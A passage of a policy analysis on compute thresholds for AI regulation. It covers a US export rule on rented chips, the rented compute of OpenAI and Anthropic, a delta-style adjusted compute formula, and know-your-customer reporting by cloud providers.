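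Morrison Foerster objects most strongly to the rule's "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. Operators had relied on the Bureau's own opinion since 2009, and a company that followed it could reasonably complain if the Bureau now treated its earlier rentals as suspect. The threat of future restrictions adds to the concern, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

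The Bureau presents the rule as a logical extension of controls that already applied to Chinese-owned companies. If the United States restricts a company's access to chips because of what the company might do with them, the same concern applies to rented chips, since the company can do most of the same things with them. This is a strong argument for counting rented capacity, but it doesn't settle whether the Bureau chose the right threshold or treated earlier rentals fairly.

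The Bureau issued the rule without prior consultation, which makes its details harder to defend. Cloud companies could have pointed out before it took effect that "linked" needs a technical definition and that the text doesn't make clear whether customers are counted together. Supporters can reply that advance notice would have encouraged more Chinese companies to lock in capacity, as Reuters reported some were already trying to do. That justifies acting quickly on new contracts, but the Bureau could still have settled the definitions while drafting the rule.

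The old objection to supercomputer controls, that customers will go elsewhere, also applies here. It is weaker for now because the threshold covers advanced American chips worldwide, and a cloud company outside the United States still needs a supply of them. The Bureau has also warned foreign governments that tolerating evasion could lead to import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export-control system. In the longer term, Chinese companies could rent or buy more Chinese chips, and the rule gives them a reason to do so.

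### The first weeks

Suppliers quickly became more cautious than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, by 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese companies. If the policy lasts, the practical limit for these neoclouds' Chinese customers will be zero instead of 757 H100s.

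A supplier has good reasons to refuse to sell to a neocloud with Chinese tenants. It can't easily monitor how many chips the neocloud rents to Chinese companies, and a small customer may later become a large one. The sale also earns the supplier little extra while other buyers are waiting for the same chips. A threshold can stop much of the activity below it when companies find it difficult to prove whether they are above or below it.

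Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. They add that the server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

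According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may resume once companies have licences. The total can't be attributed to the 12,000,000 threshold alone, because the separate licence requirement for the five countries took effect on the same day and could also delay chips for a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers.

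## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that rent

Some of the largest American AI developers also rent nearly all their chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, was using the equivalent of 1.19 million. Cloud companies owned nearly all of these chips, so a threshold on owned hardware would have counted almost none of the computing capacity either developer used. The training-run thresholds still cover both companies because they count operations regardless of who owns the chips.

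### Converting gigawatts into chips

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. At 8 bits, one H100e equals 15,832 TPP, so OpenAI's capacity was about 27.6 billion TPP, 2,300 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses, but not how many chips it has. At the end of 2023 it used about 0.2 gigawatts (GW). Its use tripled to 0.6 GW over the following year and had reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contains the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, after allowing for installation time. The mix matters because newer chips do more work per watt. The server figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that one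 gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal 1.2 million H100s.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figures cover only computing equipment or whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks the first is much more likely. If the figures cover whole sites, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e instead of 1.74 million.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore gives a wide range, from 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. Other evidence fits this range. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e.

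Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, although it ended the year with about 74% as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using more of Amazon's and Google's own chips. A regulator could avoid most of this guesswork by requiring cloud companies to report the model and number of chips each customer rents.

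### What the two companies have signed

Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine than OpenAI's because Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and has amended it twice. OpenAI has no comparable filing, so information about its contracts comes from its suppliers and from company announcements.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

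Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters story, gives at least $518 billion with six partners. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the latest amendment puts the total at $900.9 billion. The totals cover different contracts and dates, and Global Data Center Hub warns that some of the measures in the filing overlap. A threshold on contracted capacity would need a much tighter definition of what counts.

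AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) compares the two companies by the face value of their signed computing contracts, excluding data-centre leases. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion, mostly with Oracle and Microsoft, and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion.

OpenAI has also announced deals measured in gigawatts. In October 2025 it agreed a 6 GW programme with the chipmaker AMD. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI agreed to take 0.457 GW of AMD-based capacity from the neocloud TensorWave for six years.

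These deals total almost 16.5 GW, but they may overlap. TensorWave describes its deal as about 8% of the AMD programme, and OpenAI could install AMD chips on the SB Energy campus. The combined capacity could therefore be closer to 10 GW.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | Very little | Very little |
| Rented and running, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW; 1.74 million H100e | About 1.4 GW; 1.19 million H100e |
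| Contracted, November 2026 | $730.4 billion of computing contracts; 10 GW campus lease; 6 GW AMD programme | $900.9 billion, including an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not started by 30 September |
| Possible expansion | Terms not public | Up to 5 GW from Amazon over ten years; an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips for 2028–31 |

The dollar figures in the third row include some capacity that is already running. The last row is the closest thing to an option on capacity that either company has disclosed, but some of it may not be optional. Anthropic leaves the 2028–31 estimate out of its table of commitments, but Forlini describes it as capacity the company has signed up for.

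### Why dollars are a poor measure of compute

Anthropic's $900.9 billion covers payments until 2045. Only $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $900.9 billion would last almost 23 years. Treating the whole sum as today's capacity would count the same rented capacity again for each year of the lease.

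Prices also vary too much to infer how many chips a company has from what it spends. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI thinks are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s (H100e). That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI assumes about $1.34 for cloud contracts Meta signed in 2025. A regulator who applied the lower price to Google's payments would conclude that Google had rented 940,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate.

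Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and said this cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If developers were ranked by spending, one could therefore rank higher just because it had planned badly and had to buy capacity at short notice.

### What the contracts guarantee

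Large cloud contracts usually reserve capacity in return for a minimum payment. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the chips idle. However, it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic can also drop certain parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft doesn't deliver them.

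A minimum payment resembles the obligations that the SEC counts under rule 18f-4. Investors can use it to see how much Anthropic might owe if demand for Claude fell. For a compute threshold, delivery matters more, because Anthropic cannot train a model on chips that Google has not yet installed.

Other commitments are less certain. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said that $213.8 billion of its commitments, then 24% of the total, carried termination rights or depended on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits. For example, according to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic also warns that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

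Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX guarantee far less computing than the maximum they allow. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. At full delivery, the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month. If either company gave notice on both as early as possible, the agreements would be over by the end of May 2027, and Anthropic would pay at most about $25 billion from October 2026 onwards, a fifth of the maximum.

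Some leases provide no computing at first. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, the company secures data-centre space early and commits to most of the chips later. A lease on an empty building shows that Anthropic plans to expand, but the building has a TPP of zero until it has chips, and its eventual capacity depends on which chips are installed.

### Who decides what runs

Anthropic has a great deal of control over the chips it rents. Forlini reports that Anthropic's own software assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies. Anthropic can also shift capacity between research and customers. Most of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

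That control has limits. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". If a supplier can take chips back during a shortage, the developer has less control over them than over chips it owns. A regulator would need to read the contracts to find out whether suppliers have that right.

Control is hardest to assign when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its customers and runs them on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, but leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI does include the capacity that cloud companies use to sell Claude, about 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it.

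That is sensible for tracking spending, but a threshold on controlled compute should count chips toward the company that can reassign them to other work. If OpenAI cannot move Microsoft's chips from answering customers to training a new model, they belong in Microsoft's count. The same test could remove some of the chips that Anthropic pays for from Anthropic's count.

### From signature to working chips

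When TensorWave announced its 457 MW deal with OpenAI, it had 35 MW installed in total, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). TensorWave expects to deliver the first of OpenAI's capacity in 2027 and to operate more than 450 MW by early 2028. Counting contracted capacity would add the full 457 MW to OpenAI's total more than a year before most of it exists.

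Rented capacity can arrive gradually after a deal is signed. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave, a neocloud, $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid at most about $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, from which Epoch AI infers that no more than about a third of the capacity was running. CoreWeave's chief executive had promised delivery "in 2026", so the capacity was not necessarily late.

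In early 2025, many cloud companies that had received GB200 servers reportedly could not use them for months because of heat problems in the racks. Even without such problems, CoreWeave once needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

Contracts can also grow. Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week of its first filing. OpenAI's power use has roughly tripled each year, which would have been impossible if its suppliers regularly failed to deliver. Contracted capacity usually indicates what a developer will have later, and is misleading mainly when a regulator counts it as already running.

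### One set of chips, several holders

The financing of Anthropic's chips shows how easily a register could count the same hardware more than once. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, this company buys TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic. The chips will reportedly go to data centres in states including New York, Texas and Louisiana.

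Suppose the vehicle buys chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The lenders provide the money, the vehicle holds title, a data-centre operator houses and maintains the chips, and Anthropic decides what they compute. If the vehicle, the operator and Anthropic each report the chips, the register will show 300,000 H100e.

Ownership and control thresholds would both count the chips once. A control threshold would assign them to Anthropic. An ownership threshold would assign them to the vehicle, which has no researchers and trains no models, so the regulator would have the same problem as investors who looked up the owners of Archegos's shares and found only banks.

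Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. If CoreWeave owned 100,000 H100s and rented them to Microsoft, which rented them to a developer, all three companies could claim them. A count of controlled compute leaves out resellers, so it would assign the chips only to the developer.

Combining published datasets can produce the same error. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company in its data on owners, but to the developer in its data on users. Both datasets are correct, but adding Google's chips from one to Anthropic's from the other would double-count the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google. AIStockWire avoids double-counting money by leaving data-centre leases out of its total for computing contracts, since tenants often resell the space as cloud computing.

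### Developers whose parent companies own chips

Google probably owns more AI computing than any other company, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google had bought 5.0 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 3.4 million were running, because chips take weeks or months to install and Google was buying them quickly. About half of the running chips served Google's cloud business. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that roughly 1.1 million of those went to outside customers or ran other developers' models, leaving about 2.3 million for Google's own use. DeepMind's research and models used about 1.6 million.

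If the threshold is meant to measure what DeepMind can do, counting all the chips Google owns overstates it by a factor of three. That may be acceptable, because Google could give DeepMind more of the 2.3 million chips it keeps for its own use, such as those that now select advertisements. Chips under contract to outside customers are harder to reclaim. Controlled compute for the whole corporate group is therefore the better measure, because it includes the chips Google could reassign and excludes those it rents to others.

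Before SpaceX acquired it and renamed it SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its computing. At the end of 2025, counting the computing it owned or the computing it controlled would have given similar totals. SpaceX's Colossus sites near Memphis had about 554,000 H100e, and xAI used all of it, plus perhaps 60,000 H100e from elsewhere.

Owned and controlled capacity diverged within months. In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competing developer. By mid-2026, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites and had about 1.1 million left for its own laboratory. The deal with Google would reduce that to about 800,000 if SpaceX added no more chips. Neither deal would change an ownership count.

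Google rents chips to Anthropic and rents others from SpaceX. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. A threshold on owned hardware could cover most of that power by applying to only these five companies.

### Which companies each threshold would find

Suppose a regulator supervised companies that control at least 1 million H100e of working chips, and imposed stricter duties at 5 million. On Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have passed the lower threshold at the end of 2025, but neither would have reached it if the regulator had counted only the chips they owned.

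A count of contracted capacity would have applied the stricter duties to OpenAI too early. If AMD's chips deliver as much compute per watt as GB200s, OpenAI's 6 GW agreement with AMD in October 2025 alone represents about 7.3 million H100e. OpenAI was running less than a quarter of that at the end of the year. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple during 2026, which would take it past 5 million H100e about a year after its contracted capacity passed that level.

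Anthropic would probably have crossed the same threshold during 2026. Amazon's 5 GW would be about 3.8 million H100e at the efficiency of its Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic has large contracts with several other suppliers. Anthropic's working capacity by mid-2026 was probably closer to 1.7 million H100e, counting only the additions from Colossus 1 and Project Rainier.

| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | Working chips it could direct, end of 2025 (H100e) | Would a threshold of 1 million owned find it? | Would a threshold of 5 million contracted bring it in too early? |
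|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very few | 1.74 million | No, missed | Yes, by about a year |
| Anthropic | Very few | 1.19 million | No, missed | Probably, during 2026 |
| Google | 5.0 million | About 2.3 million | Yes | Depends on its undelivered orders |
| Meta | 2.3 million | About 1.8 million | Yes | No, on the deals made public in 2025 |
| SpaceX | About 0.55 million | About 0.6 million | No, correctly left out | No, on its announced plans |

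## Adjusting rated compute for what can be used

At the end of 2025, counting owned chips would have missed OpenAI, and counting contracted capacity would have applied the stricter duties to it about a year early. A regulator could try to avoid both errors by scaling each block of capacity to what the company can do with it, much as delta scales an option. The formula below is an illustration to test how well the delta adjustment works for compute. No regulator uses it, and the weights in the examples are invented.

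adjusted compute = rated performance × share controlled × availability × pooling factor

A block is a group of chips at one site under one contract. The regulator applies the formula to each block and adds up the results.

The share controlled is the fraction of the block whose workload the company decides. If it leases 400 of its 1,000 chips to others, the share is 0.6.

Availability is the chance that the company will have the chips during the period the regulator is interested in, such as a year. Chips already running under a year-long lease have an availability of 1. If a lease covers only part of the year, availability falls in proportion, so a three-month lease has an availability of 0.25.

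The pooling factor reflects how well a block of chips can work with the rest of the company's chips. The largest block gets a factor of 1, and the others get less if their connections to it are slow. The 1990s supercomputer rating similarly counted the fastest processor in full and the others at 75% or less.

Suppose the hypothetical developer in the earlier comparison of four measures has slow links between its sites, which halve the value of every block after the first.

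| Block | Chips | Share controlled | Availability this year | Pooling factor | Adjusted chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, first site | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Rented, second site | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Owned | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Right to expand next year | 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **1,800** |

The developer controls 2,600 chips, but its adjusted count is 1,800, or 28.5 million TPP.

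### Four companies and a threshold of 8,000 chips

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 8,000 H100s, or 126.7 million TPP, and applies it to four invented companies. Each company's chips are at a single site and available all year unless stated otherwise.

- A owns 10,000 chips and runs them itself.
- B owns no chips and rents 10,000.
- C is a cloud company that owns 30,000 chips and leases out all of them.
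- D rents 2,000 chips and has an option on another 20,000 at the same site, which it is 25% likely to use this year.

| Company | Owned | Controlled | Controlled, plus options in full | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 (above) | 10,000 (above) | 10,000 (above) | 10,000 (above) |
| B | 0 (below) | 10,000 (above) | 10,000 (above) | 10,000 (above) |
| C | 30,000 (above) | 0 (below) | 0 (below) | 0 (below) |
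| D | 0 (below) | 2,000 (below) | 22,000 (above) | 7,000 (below) |

A's result never changes because it owns and controls the same chips. B can do everything A can, but an ownership count misses it.

C's count drops from 30,000 to zero because its customers decide what its chips do. If customers stopped renting more than 8,000 of the chips (27%), C could use those chips itself and could quickly be above the threshold again. The regulator would still need C's help while its count was zero, because C has the records of who rents the chips.

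D is above the threshold only if the regulator counts all 20,000 chips under its option. The adjusted count includes a quarter of them, which brings D to 7,000.

For all four companies, the adjusted count gives the same result as a plain count of controlled compute. The adjustment changes the result only in less tidy cases. Suppose B's 10,000 chips are split between two sites, with 6,000 at one and 4,000 at the other. If the pooling factor for the smaller site is 0.4, B's adjusted count is 7,600, which is below the threshold. If the factor is 0.6, the count is 8,400 and B stays above it.

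The right factor also depends on what the regulator is worried about. If the concern is running copies of a finished model, the factor should be 1 and B's count should stay at 10,000, because the copies don't need to communicate with each other. A regulator worried about both training and running models would need two adjusted counts for the same company.

Lease length raises the same problem. A company that rents 20,000 chips for three months has an adjusted count of 5,000 for the year. This count works for training, where total operations matter. But during those three months, the company can run four times as many copies of a model as it could on 5,000 chips.

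### Why availability is harder to establish than delta

D's adjusted count is 7,000 chips, but it will have either 2,000 or 22,000. Another company with a firm lease on 7,000 chips would have the same adjusted count, even though it had no right to enough chips to exceed the threshold.

Delta describes how an option responds to the share price today, but D's option cannot do the work of 5,000 chips today.

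Delta also comes from market prices, while the 25% is a judgement about D's plans. D would exceed the threshold if it were more than 30% likely to use the option, and no outsider could tell 25% from 31%. The EU's disclosure rule also leaves investors some discretion, because they must estimate a share's volatility. But a regulator can compare those estimates with market data, whereas most of the evidence about D's plans would come from D.

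D's taking up its option wouldn't show that its 25% estimate was dishonest either. A regulator could look for a pattern across many companies. Suppose ten companies each report a 25% chance and eight take up their options. If their estimates were accurate and their decisions independent, eight or more would take up their options only about once in 2,400 cases. But the decisions are probably not independent, because a breakthrough or a jump in demand could lead many developers to want more chips at once.

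A company can also change its contracts to lower its count. B could replace its lease on 10,000 chips with a lease on 5,000 and an option on 5,000 that it described as 50% likely to be used. Its adjusted count would fall to 7,500, and it could take the remaining chips a week later. It could also delay installing a fast link between two sites until after the reporting date. Morrison Foerster already advise data-centre operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers, so companies are likely to arrange their capacity around whatever a rule counts. B would only have to redraft a contract to lower its count, whereas Porsche and Archegos had to trade on an enormous scale to influence share prices, and therefore delta.

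The regulator could set the availability weights itself, as the Basel Committee does for banks. It might count an option in full if the company could receive the chips within six months, and at 50% if delivery would take longer. D's count would then be 22,000 or 12,000, both above the threshold. Fixed weights would end the argument over D's intentions, but some companies would ask for delivery times of just over six months.

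Suppliers' records could provide another check. If a supplier will have 30,000 chips free this year but has sold options on 60,000, its customers together can use at most half of their options. If they estimate, on average, that they can use 70%, some of their estimates must be too high.

### Who could report the inputs

Cloud companies already record much of what the formula needs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers routinely record, for billing, which chips a customer requests and how many hours it uses them. Customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter.

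Heim and colleagues propose using the records for "compute accounting". The provider would use much the same formula as the European Commission's to calculate a rough upper limit on how much training the customer could have done. An adjusted count needs similar records, but the provider cannot supply everything the count requires.

| Input | What the provider knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
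| Rated performance | Type and number of chips | Chips the customer has elsewhere |
| Share controlled | Who signed the contract | Whether the customer has rented the chips out again |
| Availability | Start and end dates, and whether the chips are reserved | Whether the customer will use an option |
| Pooling factor | Links between the provider's own sites | Links to other providers' sites |

Availability is easiest to establish for reserved chips, which customers typically book for days or months. When customers rent chips on demand, by the second or the hour, the provider can only estimate future use from past bills.

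For the pooling factor, a provider can check which machines can communicate and how much data passes between them. It might also try to find out whether a customer is training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues describe research in which software identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy from technical records of the machines' activity. They caution that the test conditions were more uniform than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. Customers could also disguise their work, although this would usually make it less efficient. A pooling factor based on how the sites are connected would be less precise but harder to manipulate.

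### Identifying large customers

Usage records are of little help if the regulator doesn't know who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers, as banks have to identify theirs. The provider would check the customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, including anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was renting it from the customer, which would help establish the share of the capacity that the customer controlled.

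The proposed threshold was a total number of operations. The provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of that total and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. If the threshold were 8,000 chips instead, those warnings would come at 4,000 and 6,400 chips.

Egan and Heim expected few surprises, because a customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with the provider's sales team. They also expected most customers to be well below or well above the threshold. If so, the regulator would rarely need a precise adjustment, because small errors in the weights would affect few companies.

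US export rules already require some of these checks. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires recipients to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The November 2026 rule adds a duty to investigate who owns the customers. Besides names, an adjusted count would need the number of chips, dates and details of network links.

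### Customers with several providers, or none

To calculate a customer's total, somebody has to combine the records of all its providers. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that providers report every six months how much computing customers in each region had contracted. Regional totals could reveal a sudden increase but not which company caused it.

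Heim and Egan also wanted providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold. Exchanging customer lists with competitors may break antitrust law, so they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Sending the information only to the government would also reduce the antitrust problem. An adjusted count probably needs the second approach, because somebody has to add up the blocks and assess the links between them.

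Heim and colleagues doubted that a developer could easily hide a very large training run by splitting it among compute providers. If each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, and the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its share at each one below the threshold. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, few providers had enough chips to handle such a share.

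This argument is weaker for a threshold of 8,000 chips, since B could rent 2,000 from each of five providers. The regulator would therefore have to collect reports on much smaller rentals. If providers reported every customer with at least 500 chips, a company would need 17 providers to exceed 8,000 without appearing in any report.

Company A, by contrast, is its own provider, so nobody else has records of its use, and it has an interest in reporting a low figure. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases. They also discuss a register of chip sales and transfers, which would let a regulator compare A's report with what manufacturers had sold it.

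### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies promise to keep their customers' work confidential, and some offer services that use technical means to prevent the provider from seeing the data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would not require access to code or data, since the provider can calculate total compute from its bills. The adjustment for pooling could likewise use the network's layout, without anyone examining a customer's work.

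That answers only part of the objection. The identity checks that Heim and colleagues propose include owners' dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. The number of chips a developer has reserved may also reveal its plans to anyone who obtains the records. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such information is commercially sensitive and that governments might misuse it. They note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

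Foreign governments may object too. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would share some of the information. This might satisfy privacy law, but the total for a company with contracts in several countries would depend on how well those governments cooperated.

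Bank rules give some idea of what a compute scheme could cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect a compute scheme to be much cheaper because it would cover only a few customers, served by large companies that can afford the checks. In 2023 they proposed starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

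An adjusted count would lose some of this advantage. Providers would have to report smaller amounts so that the regulator could catch a customer that divides its rentals, and the regulator would have to assess every lease and link. Heim and colleagues also recognise that more rules could keep small providers out of the market and strengthen the largest ones. They suggest that a standards agency could reduce the burden by setting common methods and helping to provide free software. Fixed weights would also help, because a small provider could submit its records and leave the calculation to the regulator.

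Some customers might move to countries with fewer checks. Egan and Heim therefore want the United States to seek international agreement, although they note that it could ultimately withhold chips from countries and companies that refused to take part. Even at home, a reporting duty needs enforcement. From 1972 until 1985, US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty that year. Some bank customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress later made this a crime.

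### Better algorithms and other companies' models

A capacity count stays the same when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Pistillo and colleagues cited an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that continues, 18 months from now 2,000 chips could do what 8,000 do today. D could then reach the level that the threshold was meant to identify with the chips it already rents, without using its option.

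Egan and Heim recommend reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it if algorithms improve, or raising it if society gets better at managing the risks. Through these reviews, the regulator can keep up with methods that the whole industry uses. But if one developer keeps a discovery secret, the regulator won't know that the developer's chips can do more than a competitor's.

A company can also use another company's model without controlling any chips. Under the assumptions used earlier for running a model, 8,000 H100s can process about 16 million tokens a second. A customer that bought this much output through an API would be using the equivalent of 8,000 H100s, but its controlled and adjusted counts would both be zero. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, so their proposals would not necessarily identify this customer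 either.

A regulator could convert the tokens a customer buys into an equivalent number of chips and add them to the customer's total. This would be a reasonable measure of how many copies of the model the customer can run. But it would overstate what the customer can train, because the customer can use the supplier's chips only to run the model.

Downloaded models cause a similar problem for training. At 40% utilisation, a company with 8,000 H100s would need about a year to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If it started from another company's model trained with that many operations, it might need only a fraction of that time to adapt it. The Diffusion Rule let approved data centres fine-tune the advanced models covered by the rule, using up to 25% of the original training operations, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the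 maximum fine-tuning would take the company's 8,000 chips about three months. The company's capacity count would be the same whether it started from its own model or someone else's.
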